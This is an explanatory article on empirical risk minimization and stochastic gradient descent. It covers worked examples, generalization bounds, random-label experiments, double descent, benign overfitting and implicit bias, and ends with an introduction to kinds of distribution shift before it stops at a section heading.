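# Empirical risk minimization with stochastic gradient descent, and why it fails under distribution shift

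## What empirical risk minimization and stochastic gradient descent are

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is the principle of choosing, from a family of candidate models, the one with the smallest average error on a fixed set of examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the usual way to search for that model. It starts with arbitrary settings and improves them in many small steps, each using only a few examples. Most machine learning today uses this method or a close relative, from spam filters to the first stage of training the language models behind chatbots. The resulting models tend to do well on new data from the same source as the training data. Their accuracy often drops when the source changes, for example to another hospital, another camera, or another background behind the same object. Researchers call any difference between the training data and the data in use a distribution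 shift.

### Population risk, and the average that stands in for it

Suppose a clinic wants a program that predicts from a patient's temperature whether the patient has flu. The temperature is the input, x, and the correct answer is the label, y. A model f is a function from inputs to predictions, usually with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters. The loss is a number for how bad a single prediction was; in the simplest case it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. What the clinic cares about is the population risk,

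R(f) = E[loss(f(x), y)],

where E stands for the average over every pair (x, y) that the source of patients could produce, with each pair weighted by its probability. With the 0-or-1 loss this is just the error rate on patients in general. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows the distribution of patients. But the clinic has records of n past patients, and from these it can compute the empirical risk,

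Rₙ(f) = (1/n) · [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)].

ERM minimizes Rₙ instead of R. The clinic picks the f with the smallest Rₙ and assumes that its R is also close to the smallest possible.

In *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, Vapnik states the assumptions behind empirical risk minimization. Inputs are drawn independently from a fixed but unknown distribution, a "supervisor" labels them according to a second fixed distribution, and the learning machine can implement a given set of functions. Independent draws and fixed distributions together make up the i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) assumption, which means that training examples and later examples are all independent draws from the same distribution.

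Even under that assumption, ERM can go wrong. In *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016) give the example of a function that memorizes the training examples, returns the stored label for each, and answers arbitrarily on any other input. Its empirical risk is zero, but it is useless on new examples. ERM therefore needs a restricted family of models, or some other way to prefer some models over others.

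The theory behind ERM dates from 1962, when Vladimir Vapnik, a new doctoral student, and Alexey Chervonenkis, an engineer, began working together in Moscow at what is now the Institute of Control Sciences. *Alexey Chervonenkis's Bibliography* (Gammerman and Vovk, 2015) describes the resistance the pair met. For any single decision rule, the error rate on a large sample is probably close to the true error rate. Their colleagues reasoned that this must also be true of the rule the algorithm picks. Chervonenkis told one of them in 1965 that the chance of meeting a syphilitic at random in Moscow is tiny, but that looking for the best decision rule is like a trip to a venereal clinic. Choosing the rule with the fewest training errors favors rules whose error rate is lower on the training sample than on new data.

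ERM therefore needs a guarantee that covers the whole family of models at once. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) stated the problem in that form and gave the proofs in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*. They had announced the results in a three-page note in 1968, and *In hindsight* (Bottou, 2013) places the true beginnings of statistical learning theory in that note. Uniform guarantees like these imply bounds on the generalization gap, the difference between a model's population risk and its empirical risk.

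### The SGD update

ERM names a target and leaves open how to reach it. For a neural network with millions of parameters or more, no formula gives the minimizer. What a computer can do is work out the gradient, the list of slopes that show how the empirical risk changes as each parameter changes, and move every parameter a little way downhill. The exact gradient takes a pass over all n examples for a single step. SGD draws a small random mini-batch instead, averages the gradient of the loss over that batch to get g, and updates the parameters w by

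w ← w − η·g,

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

The clinic's problem is small enough to do by hand. Let x be the temperature in degrees above 37.5, and let y be +1 for flu and −1 for no flu. A logistic model with a single parameter w assigns flu the probability 1/(1 + e^(−wx)). A suitable loss for one patient is log(1 + e^(−ywx)), which is small when the model assigns a high probability to the right answer. The slope of this loss with respect to w is −yx/(1 + e^(ywx)), which equals −yx/2 at the starting point w = 0.

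| Patient | x | y | Slope of the loss at w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +1 | −0.5 |
| B | 2 | −1 | +1.0 |
| C | 3 | +1 | −1.5 |
| D | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |

The full gradient is the mean of the four slopes, −0.375. If we draw a mini-batch of two patients, B and C, then g = (1.0 − 1.5)/2 = −0.25, and with η = 0.4 the update is w ← 0 − 0.4 × (−0.25) = 0.1. The average loss over all four patients falls from 0.693 to 0.660, although the update did not use A or D.

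There are six ways to draw two patients from four, and the six batch gradients are +0.25, −1.0, −0.5, −0.25, +0.25 and −1.0. Their mean equals the full gradient, −0.375, so g is an unbiased estimate of it. This holds because every example is equally likely to be in the batch, so the errors cancel when averaged over all possible batches. A single batch can still be off. Two of the six would move w in the wrong direction, and SGD relies on many small steps to average out such errors.

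The idea predates its use in machine learning. Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, wanted to find the level x at which an unknown function takes a given value α, when each experiment at x returns only a noisy reading y. They had bioassay in mind, where an experimenter sets a dose and learns only whether the subject responded. Their rule moves from x to x + a·(α − y), where the step size a shrinks like 1/n at the nth step. This is slow enough for the steps to cover any distance and fast enough for the effect of the noise to vanish. If the unknown function is the slope of the risk and α is zero, the rule is SGD with one parameter. Robbins and Monro also considered averaging a group of readings before each move, as mini-batch SGD does.

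### Why rough steps on more data can beat exact minimization

Bottou and colleagues argue for small batches using the example of a training set that consists of ten copies of a smaller one. A full-gradient step on it takes ten times as much computation as on the smaller set and is no better, while an SGD step takes the same amount on either. Large real data sets do not repeat exactly, but they contain a good deal of near-repetition.

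The difference also appears in theory, at least when the risk is shaped like a single bowl. To get within ε of the smallest empirical risk, full-gradient descent needs work proportional to n·log(1/ε), while SGD needs work proportional to 1/ε, whatever the value of n. With a million examples and ε = 0.001, ignoring constants, full-gradient descent needs about seven million single-example gradients and SGD needs one thousand. With ε = 0.00000001, full-gradient descent needs about 18 million and SGD needs 100 million. SGD gets near the minimum quickly but settles on it slowly, so the case for using it depends on how much precision is needed.

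Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, argued that usually nobody does. They split the excess of a trained model's population risk over the lowest achievable risk into three parts:

- Approximation error is the excess that remains for the best model in the family, because the family may not contain the ideal function.
- Estimation error comes from minimizing the average over n examples when the goal is the average over the whole population.
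- Optimization error comes from stopping the search before it has reached the minimum of the empirical risk.

A richer family of models lowers the approximation error but tends to raise the estimation error. More examples lower the estimation error. More computation per example lowers only the optimization error, and reducing that far below the other two has little benefit. For example, if the sample determines the risk only to within 0.01, computing the minimum to eight decimals gives no useful improvement.

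When data are scarce and computing time is plentiful, one can minimize the training error almost exactly, and the third term becomes negligible. When computing time is the limit, refining the minimum leaves less time to process new examples. In Bottou and Bousquet's analysis, the time SGD needs to bring the excess error (beyond what the family imposes) down to ε grows like 1/ε. For full-gradient descent, ignoring logarithmic factors, it grows like 1/ε in the most favourable statistical conditions and like 1/ε² in the least favourable. Halving the excess error then takes SGD about twice as long and full-gradient descent, in the least favourable case, about four times as long. SGD can therefore reach a lower excess error in the same computing time, even though it is worse at minimizing the training error.

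The proof covers convex problems, where every local minimum is also a global one, in which predictions depend linearly on the parameters. Neural networks satisfy neither condition. For them, Bottou and colleagues can show only that SGD spends more and more of its time where the gradient is small, which need not be near the lowest point. ERM also does not distinguish between models that fit the training data equally well, whereas a run of SGD returns one of them. The tendency to return some kinds of model rather than others is called implicit bias. Zhao's (2026) monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence*, therefore studies representation, training dynamics and statistical selection as one coupled system, whereas the classical theory studied a family of functions and a sample size.

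All three terms are defined on the distribution that supplied the training examples, so the decomposition does not include the error that appears when the distribution changes.

### The routine, and the assumption inside the test score

In practice, an engineer shuffles the examples and splits them into a training set, a validation set and a test set. The engineer runs SGD on the training set several times, varying the learning rate, the number of layers and the size of the layers, then compares the resulting models on the validation set and keeps the best. The engineer uses the test set only after making this choice, to estimate the population risk of the chosen model. The test set is necessary for the reason Chervonenkis gave. The chosen model did best on the validation set partly by luck, so its validation score overstates how good it is.

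The length of training is also one of the settings. As SGD runs, the empirical risk keeps falling, while the loss on the validation set typically falls for a time and then rises. Early stopping means keeping the parameters from around the point where the validation loss is lowest. Bottou and colleagues note that this often gives a lower population risk than fully minimizing the empirical risk, and that limited computing budgets often make it necessary anyway.

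If all the clinic's records come from one building in one winter, shuffling them before the split puts patients from that building and that winter into all three sets. Suppose the clinic's thermometer reads half a degree high. The model adjusts to this during training, and the adjustment also works on the test patients because they had the same thermometer. The random split builds the i.i.d. assumption into both training and evaluation, so the evaluation cannot reveal that the assumption fails elsewhere. A high test score is good evidence of low population risk under the distribution of those records. It is evidence about a clinic across town only if we also assume that the patients and thermometers there are similar. Splitting by clinic or by date would instead test the model on clinics or later months that were left out of training, and the score is often lower.

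### Language models, and where practice leaves the textbook

Pretraining, the first and longest stage in building a language model, has the same form. The input is a stretch of text, the label is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one quarter gives 1.39. Training lowers the average loss over a very large body of text. Minimizing this average is the same as maximizing the likelihood of the text, and Vapnik lists maximum likelihood among the classical methods that are instances of ERM. The population is whatever mixture of web pages, books and code the developers put together. Neighbouring tokens in a document are far from independent, so the i.i.d. assumption applies at best to whole documents or passages. Later stages of training,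 such as reinforcement learning, use other objectives.

The optimizer is usually a variant of SGD such as Adam. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second, so that each parameter gets its own step size. Adam still uses mini-batch gradients. Bottou and colleagues point out that when SGD samples examples without repeats, one can regard it as minimizing the population risk directly until the examples run out. A run that goes through its text only once samples this way.

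Few people carry out ERM exactly, and the first departure is in the loss. People care about a classifier's error rate, but it changes in jumps as the parameters move and is flat in between, so its gradient doesn't show which way to move them. Engineers therefore minimize a smooth surrogate, such as the logarithmic loss in the flu example, and report the error rate afterwards. The surrogate can still differ between models that classify every training example correctly, because it is lower when a model gives the correct labels higher probability.

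The second departure, regularization, adds a penalty to the empirical risk, most often a multiple of the sum of squared parameters (weight decay), so that training favours smaller parameters over a slightly better fit. Vapnik reports results on handwritten digits from the US Postal database, with 9,709 training and 2,007 test examples. A five-layer network that minimized plain empirical risk misread 5.1% of the test digits, and the same architecture with a special form of weight decay misread 4.1%, compared with about 2.5% for people.

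Data augmentation changes the training sample, whereas weight decay and early stopping only favour some models over others. The engineer adds cropped, mirrored or recoloured copies of the training images with their original labels, and the average loss then includes these copies. The engineer assumes that each alteration leaves the correct label the same, which is true of mirroring a cat but not a road sign with text. Augmentation therefore changes the distribution that the model trains on, but only in ways the engineer thought of.

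## Why trained networks do well on new data from the same source

Image classifiers with more parameters than training images can label every training image correctly and still get most new images from the same source right. In classical learning theory, the generalization gap is small because the family of models is limited, but this explanation fails for networks this large. Researchers have proposed several other explanations, including the network's architecture and a tendency of SGD to find good models among the many that fit the data.

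### The classical argument

Suppose a single model f is chosen before anyone looks at the data, and the loss always lies between 0 and 1, as the 0-or-1 loss does. If the n examples are independent draws from one distribution, the empirical risk is an average of n independent numbers between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the empirical risk differs from the population risk by more than t is at most 2e^(−2nt²). The loss has to be bounded because otherwise a very rare example with a very large loss could dominate the population risk without appearing in the sample.

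Training, however, picks its model after looking at the data. Suppose it picks from a family H with a finite number |H| of models. The probability that at least one of them has a gap larger than t is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities, 2|H|e^(−2nt²). If we set this equal to a small number δ and solve for t, we get the finite-class bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in H satisfies

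gap ≤ √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)).

This is the simplest form of uniform convergence, and it applies to whichever model training picks. Vapnik and Chervonenkis extended it to infinite families by replacing the number of models, |H|, with a measure of capacity. The best-known measure, the VC dimension, is the size of the largest set of inputs to which the family can give every possible combination of labels.

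A held-out test set is the easy case because the engineer has already fixed a single model, so |H| = 1. With 10,000 test images and δ = 0.05, the bound is √(3.69/20,000) = 0.0136, so the measured test error is within about 1.4 percentage points of the population error rate, with 95% confidence.

The same formula gives a much looser bound when applied to the training error of a large network. A network with 25.6 million parameters, each a 32-bit number, has 2 to the power of 819 million possible settings, so ln|H| is about 568 million. With 1.28 million training images, the bound is √(568 million / 2.56 million), or about 15, which gives no information because an error rate can't exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 0.05 would require about 114 billion images or a network with fewer than 290 parameters.

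The bound might be this loose only because it relies on a crude count. Many parameter settings compute the same function, and SGD might reach only a small, simple part of the family. If so, a finer measure of capacity could still explain the small gap between training and test error.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this possibility by replacing the labels of standard image collections with random ones. They used CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 in a thousand classes. They kept the images, architectures and SGD settings the same. Random labels are unrelated to the images, so accuracy on new images can only be at chance level. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains, a family of low effective capacity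 would still have a small gap between training and test error, so its training error would have to be high.

| Network and data | Labels | Regularization | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR10 | true | augmentation, weight decay | 100.0% | 89.05% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR10 | true | none | 100.0% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR10 | random | none | 100.0% | 9.78% |
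| Inception V3, ImageNet | true | augmentation, weight decay, dropout | 92.18% | 77.84% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | true | none | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | random | none | 95.20% | 0.11% |

When Zhang and colleagues trained networks on random labels, the training error was close to zero. Inception V3 memorized 95% of more than a million random labels without having its settings adjusted for the task. Training took longer than with the true labels, but only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images made of Gaussian noise. When only some of the CIFAR10 labels were random, the networks learned the pattern that remained and memorized the rest, so they still fitted all the labels, but test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

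The experiment rules out one explanation, that networks generalize because their architecture and training procedure cannot fit arbitrary labels. The small Inception network without regularization had a gap between training and test accuracy of 14 points on the true labels and 90 points on the random ones. The architecture, images, number of examples and optimizer were the same in both runs. Any upper bound on the gap computed from these alone must be at least 90 points to be valid for the random labels, so it cannot explain a gap of 14. This applies to bounds based on the VC dimension and to those based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can match random plus and minus signs and is close to its maximum of 1 here.

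The theorems about uniform convergence remain true, and the experiment does not rule out any explanation that uses the real labels. Zhao lists margins, norms, compression, prior distributions, the geometry of the data and the bias of the algorithm as possible parts of such an explanation.

Explicit regularization is probably not the main reason trained networks do well on new data from the same source. Turning off augmentation and weight decay lowered the small Inception network's accuracy on CIFAR10 by three percentage points. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 18 points, a large drop, but was still about 600 times the chance level. Most of the networks also fit random labels with weight decay on, although AlexNet, an older architecture, failed to converge.

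Some later bounds do better by considering what training did with the particular labels. A PAC-Bayes bound replaces ln|H| with a measure of the distance between two distributions over parameters, one fixed before training and one chosen afterwards. If fitting the data takes only a small move away from the first distribution, the bound is small even for a network with very many parameters. Zhao reports that this approach has given informative bounds for networks of the size people use on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

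### Double descent

The same puzzle arises in linear regression, where the solutions are easy to calculate. With fewer parameters than examples, least squares normally has a single best solution. With more parameters than examples, infinitely many solutions fit exactly. Suppose there is one example, with input (1, 2) and label 5, and the model predicts w₁ + 2w₂. The parameters (1, 2), (5, 0) and (−5, 5) all fit it, and their lengths are about 2.2, 5 and 7.1. Of all the exact fits, (1, 2) is the shortest, which makes it the minimum-norm solution.

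Suppose a linear model is trained on one example, with input (1, 2) and label 5. Many parameter vectors fit it, and gradient descent from zero reaches the shortest, which is also (1, 2). The gradient of the squared error is always a multiple of the input, so the parameters stay on the line through the origin and (1, 2). If the loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 0.1, they move to (0.5, 1), then to (0.75, 1.5), and keep approaching (1, 2). Zhang and colleagues argue more generally that every SGD step in linear regression adds a multiple of some training input, so a run that starts at zero can only reach linear combinations of the training inputs, and exactly one of these fits all the labels. This tendency towards short parameter vectors comes from the algorithm and its starting point, and is the simplest case of implicit bias.

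In many experiments, test error falls as the model grows, rises to a peak around the point where the model can just fit all the training data, and then falls again. This pattern, called double descent, differs from the U-shaped curve that textbooks used to draw, in which test error falls and then rises as the model begins to fit noise. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Johannsen, 2026) reviews reports of double descent in decision trees, random-feature models and deep networks, and of a similar curve as training time increases.

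The peak is easy to compute for linear regression if the inputs are Gaussian with the same variance in every direction. A standard result on random matrices gives the average excess risk due to label noise as p/(n − p − 1) times the noise variance when the number of parameters p is well below n, and n/(p − n − 1) times the noise variance when p is well above it. For n = 1,000 this gives:

| Parameters p | Excess risk from noise, as a multiple of the noise variance |
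|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 |
| 500 | 1.0 |
| 900 | 9.1 |
| 1,100 | 10.1 |
| 2,000 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 |

When the number of parameters p equals the number of training examples n, only one setting of the parameters fits the data exactly. It has to reproduce the noise in every label, which usually takes very large parameters. With more parameters, many settings fit exactly, and the one with the smallest norm can reproduce the same noise with small parameters, so the noise distorts new predictions less.

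But the model with 10,000 parameters is still a poor predictor here. A thousand examples determine only a thousand of the 10,000 directions, and the minimum-norm solution is zero along the others. On average, it keeps a tenth of the squared length of the true parameter vector. The second descent produces a good model only if most of the signal lies in a few directions that the data determine well.

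### When fitting the noise does no harm

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the minimum-norm solution predicts almost as well as the best linear rule although it fits noisy labels exactly. The answer depends on how much the inputs vary along different directions. Write these variances from largest to smallest as λ₁, λ₂ and so on. For the directions after the kth, define the effective rank as

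Rₖ = (sum of the remaining λ)² / (sum of the squares of the remaining λ).

Up to constant factors, label noise adds (k/n + n/Rₖ) times the noise variance to the risk, where k is the number of high-variance directions. Rₖ equals the number of remaining directions if their variances are all equal, and it gets smaller as they become more unequal. Bartlett and colleagues choose the smallest k for which the remaining variances add up to more than a constant times n times the largest of them.

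Suppose there are 1,000 examples, ten directions with variance 1, and 100,000 directions with variance 0.0001. Then k = 10 and Rₖ = 100,000, and the noise adds about 10/1,000 + 1,000/100,000 = 0.02 times its variance to the error on new data. The first term is the usual error from estimating ten parameters from 1,000 examples, and the second, equally large, comes from memorizing the noise.

Memorizing the noise does little harm to predictions on new inputs because each example's components along the 100,000 weak directions act as a fingerprint. The squared length of a fingerprint is about 10, while the overlap between two different fingerprints is typically about 0.03. The minimum-norm solution stores most of each label's noise along that example's own fingerprint. A new input has a different fingerprint, so it picks up only about 0.3% of the noise from any one training example. These contributions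 have random signs, so a thousand of them mostly cancel.

The total variance must also be small compared with n, or the solution loses too much of the signal, as in the 10,000-parameter case above. In this example, the total variance is 20 and n is 1,000. Benign overfitting therefore needs many more unimportant directions than examples, each with low variance.

How far this carries over to deep networks is uncertain. Bartlett and colleagues note that their assumptions fail even for very wide networks that behave almost like linear models, and they leave the extension open. Shamir (2022) showed in *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* that, in his data model, the minimum-norm solution generally tends towards a wrong answer if the true relation between inputs and labels is not linear, which makes the overfitting harmful. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) reports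 that results for Gaussian inputs can change completely for other inputs when the algorithm minimizes a different norm.

Even when overfitting is benign, it can be hard to prove that from the training data. According to *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (2020), a broad class of bounds that depend on the fitted model must be too large by a constant for some harmless-looking distribution. A smaller parameter norm is not a reliable sign of a better model either. On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues got 1.2% test error from a minimum-norm solution with norm 220. Preprocessing the images halved the error to 0.6% but raised the norm to 390.

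### The maximum-margin theorem

Classification needs a different analysis, because the logistic loss never reaches zero. A linear classifier predicts the sign of w·x, and the training data is separable if some w classifies every example correctly. Lengthening such a w always lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum and gradient descent increases the length of w without limit. The predictions depend only on the direction of w, and many directions separate the data.

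Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that the direction of w converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier. The margin of an example is its distance from the boundary between the two classes, which is y(w·x) divided by the length of w. The maximum-margin classifier puts the boundary as far as possible from the closest example. *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* (Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi, 2026) starts from this theorem.

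For example, when w has length 10, the slope of the logistic loss is roughly e^(−10) for an example with margin 1 and e^(−20) for an example with margin 2, so the closer example has about 22,000 times as much influence on the next step. The boundary keeps moving away from the closest examples until several are equally close and no change of direction can increase the smallest margin. This takes a long time because the gradient shrinks exponentially with the length of w, so the length grows only like the logarithm of the number of steps. If w reaches a certain length after a thousand steps, it reaches twice that length after about a million.

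Unlike capacity, the margin can distinguish true labels from random ones. With enough dimensions, a linear classifier can separate random labels too, but the largest possible margin is usually smaller than for labels that follow a pattern. Some bounds on a linear classifier's error depend on the margin relative to the size of the inputs, regardless of the number of parameters. Such a bound can be small for the true labels and too large to be useful for the random ones.

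In networks, the bias also depends on how the parameters enter the model. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, studied a model in which each coefficient of a linear function is a product of several parameters, one per layer. This model can represent the same functions as ordinary linear regression, but starting from small values, gradient descent and SGD lead to solutions with few non-zero coefficients, whereas ordinary regression would give the shortest coefficient vector. The step size changes the result slightly, and this effect disappears as the steps get smaller. A coefficient that is a product of small numbers grows slowly at first and then faster, so the most useful coefficients get large before the others have changed much. This preference for simple solutions helps when the true function is simple, but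 it can also cause failures when the data distribution changes.

SGD's bias is not always the best one. *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression* (Varma and Hassibi, 2025) cites an experiment by Azizan and Hassibi with mirror descent, a family of algorithms that includes SGD. In linear regression, each member of the family converges to the parameters that fit the training data exactly and are smallest by that member's own measure of size. On a network with 11 million parameters trained on CIFAR10, a member that penalizes large parameters much more heavily than SGD did better than SGD, while one that favours sparse solutions did worse.

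Braun and colleagues show that generalization can depend heavily on the optimizer, at least in a linear model with matrix inputs. Each input contains a class signal and its own perturbation, which the model can use to memorize a wrong label. In one simulation with 100 training examples, they flipped each label with probability 0.45 and compared gradient descent with spectral gradient descent, an idealized version of the Muon optimizer now common for large networks. Both methods fitted all the corrupted labels after one step. When the perturbations shared a common direction, spectral gradient descent predicted the true labels of new examples almost perfectly, while gradient descent was near chance. Gradient descent did much better when the perturbations were spread over many directions. They also prove that spectral gradient descent can fit the data and generalize well after one step, then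 generalize substantially worse with further training.

### Stability and flat minima

Algorithmic stability also connects the training algorithm to the gap between training loss and loss on new data. An algorithm is uniformly stable if replacing one training example, whatever its label, changes the loss on any input by at most a small amount β. The average gap is then at most β. Hardt and colleagues proved a bound on β for SGD that grows with the number of steps, so a short run has a small gap.

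Zhang and colleagues object that uniform stability cannot depend on the labels. A network that memorizes random labels classifies its training images correctly but does no better than chance on other images, so including an image in the training set can change the loss on it by almost the maximum. Long training of such a network is therefore not uniformly stable, even with the true labels. Hardt and colleagues' bound for networks covers only a few passes over the data. The objection does not apply to weaker forms of stability that take the labels into account, but researchers have found these hard to use.

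Another idea is that SGD tends to stop in flat minima, where small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss, and that flat minima generalize better. The noise in small batches might push the parameters out of sharp minima. Johannsen trained networks with small and large batches and found that the large-batch solutions were 11.8 times as sharp, measured by the largest curvature of the loss, and did 1.61 percentage points worse on test data. This is one author's experiment on small benchmarks, and it can't separate the effect of flatness from other effects of batch size.

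Dinh and colleagues raised the standard objection that sharp minima can generalize too. Many networks use the ReLU activation, which passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying the weights into a ReLU unit by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, but makes the curvature along the outgoing weights 100 times larger. Larger factors can make a minimum as sharp as one likes without changing any predictions. Zhang and colleagues point out that in linear regression the curvature is the same at every exact fit, so it can't explain why some fits generalize better than others. Raw sharpness therefore cannot be the cause of differences in generalization, though a measure of flatness that is unaffected by such rescaling might still be useful.

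### Whether gradient descent is needed

According to the volume hypothesis, among all parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well may take up far more of the space than those that don't. Almost any method of finding a fit would then usually find one that generalizes well, whereas all the accounts of implicit bias assume that the training method has to select for good solutions. One can test the hypothesis with Guess and Check, which draws parameters at random until a setting fits the training data.

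Experiments with real networks conflict on whether gradient descent is needed for generalization. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) describes two such experiments. Chiang and colleagues found that Guess and Check generalized about as well as gradient descent. Peleg and Hein pointed to confounding factors in that comparison and found that Guess and Check did worse, especially in wide networks.

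Alexander and colleagues studied matrix factorization, a simplified setting in which they could prove results. The task is to recover an unknown low-rank matrix from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. The model is a product of several weight matrices, as in a network with one matrix per layer, with an optional activation function between them. In their experiments, the unknown matrix had 25 entries and rank one. They trained the model on 15 measurements and tested it on the ten remaining independent combinations of entries.

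They proved that as the width grows, Guess and Check gets worse until it is no better than drawing one random setting and ignoring the data. The entries of a product of wide random matrices behave like independent Gaussian variables, so fitting the 15 measurements gives no information about the other ten combinations. With two layers, no activation function and suitable measurements, gradient descent from a small random start provably recovers the matrix at any width. So in some cases, whether a network that fits its training data also does well on new data depends entirely on the choice of algorithm.

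Depth had the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is usually close to a matrix of rank one. If the unknown matrix also has rank one, a random deep model that fits the measurements is probably close to it, and the probability that the model isn't close shrinks in proportion to one over the depth. The experiments agreed with both theorems. Gradient descent did well throughout, though less well with leaky ReLU, which the theorems don't cover. Because the depth theorem assumes that the unknown matrix has the rank-one form that depth produces, it shows that random search can succeed when the architecture suits the problem. The two theorems also use different prior distributions, because only the depth theorem rescales the product to a fixed size.

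Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a result supporting the volume hypothesis for ReLU networks. They draw the parameters of a network of width W and depth D uniformly from all the settings within a fixed range that fit the data. Their main assumption is that some much smaller network, of width w and depth d, closely approximates the true relation. With high probability, the random network's error rate is then at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. An error is a prediction that misses the true value by more than a small tolerance.

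The proof compares the volume of bad parameter settings that fit the data with the volume of good ones. A bad setting, with an error rate of at least t, fits n independent examples with probability at most e^(−nt), so on average the bad settings that fit the data take up at most a fraction e^(−nt) of the parameter space. For the good settings, Madhow and Wang build copies of the small network inside the large one. In each layer, w units copy the small network, and the biases of all other units are so negative that these units always output zero. The weights leaving those units can therefore take any value. The copied weights can also vary a little without changing the output much. The small network therefore corresponds to a large volume of settings of the large network that behave almost identically, and with enough examples this volume far exceeds that of the bad settings that fit the data.

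The quantity in the bound can be much smaller than the number of parameters. A large network with W = 1,000 and D = 20 has roughly 20 million parameters. If a network with w = 10 and d = 3 can represent the true function, the quantity in the bound is 10 × 3 × 1,000 × 20 = 600,000. The random-label experiment does not contradict this argument, because no small network represents random labels and so the guarantee does not apply to them.

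The guarantee also covers some label noise. If m of the labels are wrong, the bound becomes about W(wD + m)d/n, even though the network has to fit the wrong labels. When a fixed share ε of the labels is wrong, the bound cannot fall much below W times ε. For a width of 1,000 and 1% wrong labels, this is 10, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. So for wide networks, the theorem is useful only if almost all the labels are correct. Madhow and Wang support it with proofs rather than experiments, and they call their random draw an unrealistic learning rule.

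The two papers are compatible because they study different networks. The width theorem of Alexander and colleagues applies to activations that are symmetric about the origin, such as tanh, and to weights that shrink as the network gets wider. Madhow and Wang use ReLU units, which biases can switch off, and weights from a fixed range. Their bound also gets weaker as W grows. Together the results make it likely that architecture partly explains why networks generalize, and they rule out the claim that the algorithm never matters. Neither paper measures how much architecture and the algorithm each contribute in a network of practical size.

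SGD's clearest contribution is finding weights that fit the training data. Nobody could train a modern network by random guessing. Even with the 25-entry matrix, Alexander and colleagues had to abandon ReLU because Guess and Check needed too many draws. In the random-label experiment, SGD fitted meaningless labels almost as easily as real ones, which shows that a network can fit its training data without generalizing. A theory of SGD still has to explain why gradient descent generalizes in wide models where random fits don't, and why optimizers that fit the same examples equally well can perform differently on new ones.

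## What distribution shift is, and which guarantee it removes

The guarantees for data from a single source all concern the distribution P that the data come from. If people use the model on data from a different distribution Q, the guarantees still hold for the risk under P, but they do not cover the risk under Q, which is now the one that matters. This violates the assumption that the examples come from the distribution on which people will use the model, though the examples may still be independent of each other.

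Zhao writes the risk in use as

R(f; Q) = R(f; P) + Δ(f),

where Δ is the price of changing distributions. More training examples, a smaller family of models and a larger test set all give better control of the risk under P, but none of them limits Δ. However precisely the engineer measures the error rate under P, the error rate under Q could still be anything from 0 to 100%.

### Four kinds of shift

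We can factor the joint probability of an input x and a label y in two ways, as P(x, y) = P(x)·P(y|x) = P(y)·P(x|y), where P(y|x) is the probability of the label given the input. The usual names for shifts depend on which factor changes. Each kind of shift can happen at the flu clinic, where x is the temperature reading.

| Shift | What stays the same | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | label given input | inputs | More patients arrive with high readings, but each reading means the same chance of flu as before |
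| Label | input given label | labels | An epidemic raises the share of patients with flu, who run the same temperatures as before |
| Concept | nothing in particular | label given input | The old thermometer read half a degree high and the new one is accurate |
| Subpopulation | the relation within each group | sizes of the groups | Children go from a tenth of the patients to half |

Label shift can reverse the more likely diagnosis even when the disease itself hasn't changed. Suppose a temperature of 38.5°C is ten times as common among patients with flu as among the others. If 5% of patients have flu, the odds that a patient with that temperature has it are 10 to 19, a probability of 34%. If 30% have flu, the odds are 30 to 7, a probability of 81%.

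Zhao warns that people often pick one of these names without checking whether the part that should stay the same does. If the epidemic strain also causes higher fevers, label shift is the wrong description, and a correction based on it will be wrong too.

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, divide shifts differently. They describe each image by a few attributes, such as shape, color or hospital, one of which is the label. They assume that images with the same attributes look alike in training and testing, and that only the frequencies of the attributes change. A spurious correlation is a link between two attributes that is present in training but absent in testing. In low-data drift, some value of an attribute, such as red, is rare in training but common in testing, and in unseen data shift it is missing from training altogether. This division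 suits image problems better, because the term "covariate shift" doesn't distinguish a few more red objects from a color absent from training.

### Spurious features, shortcuts and overfitting

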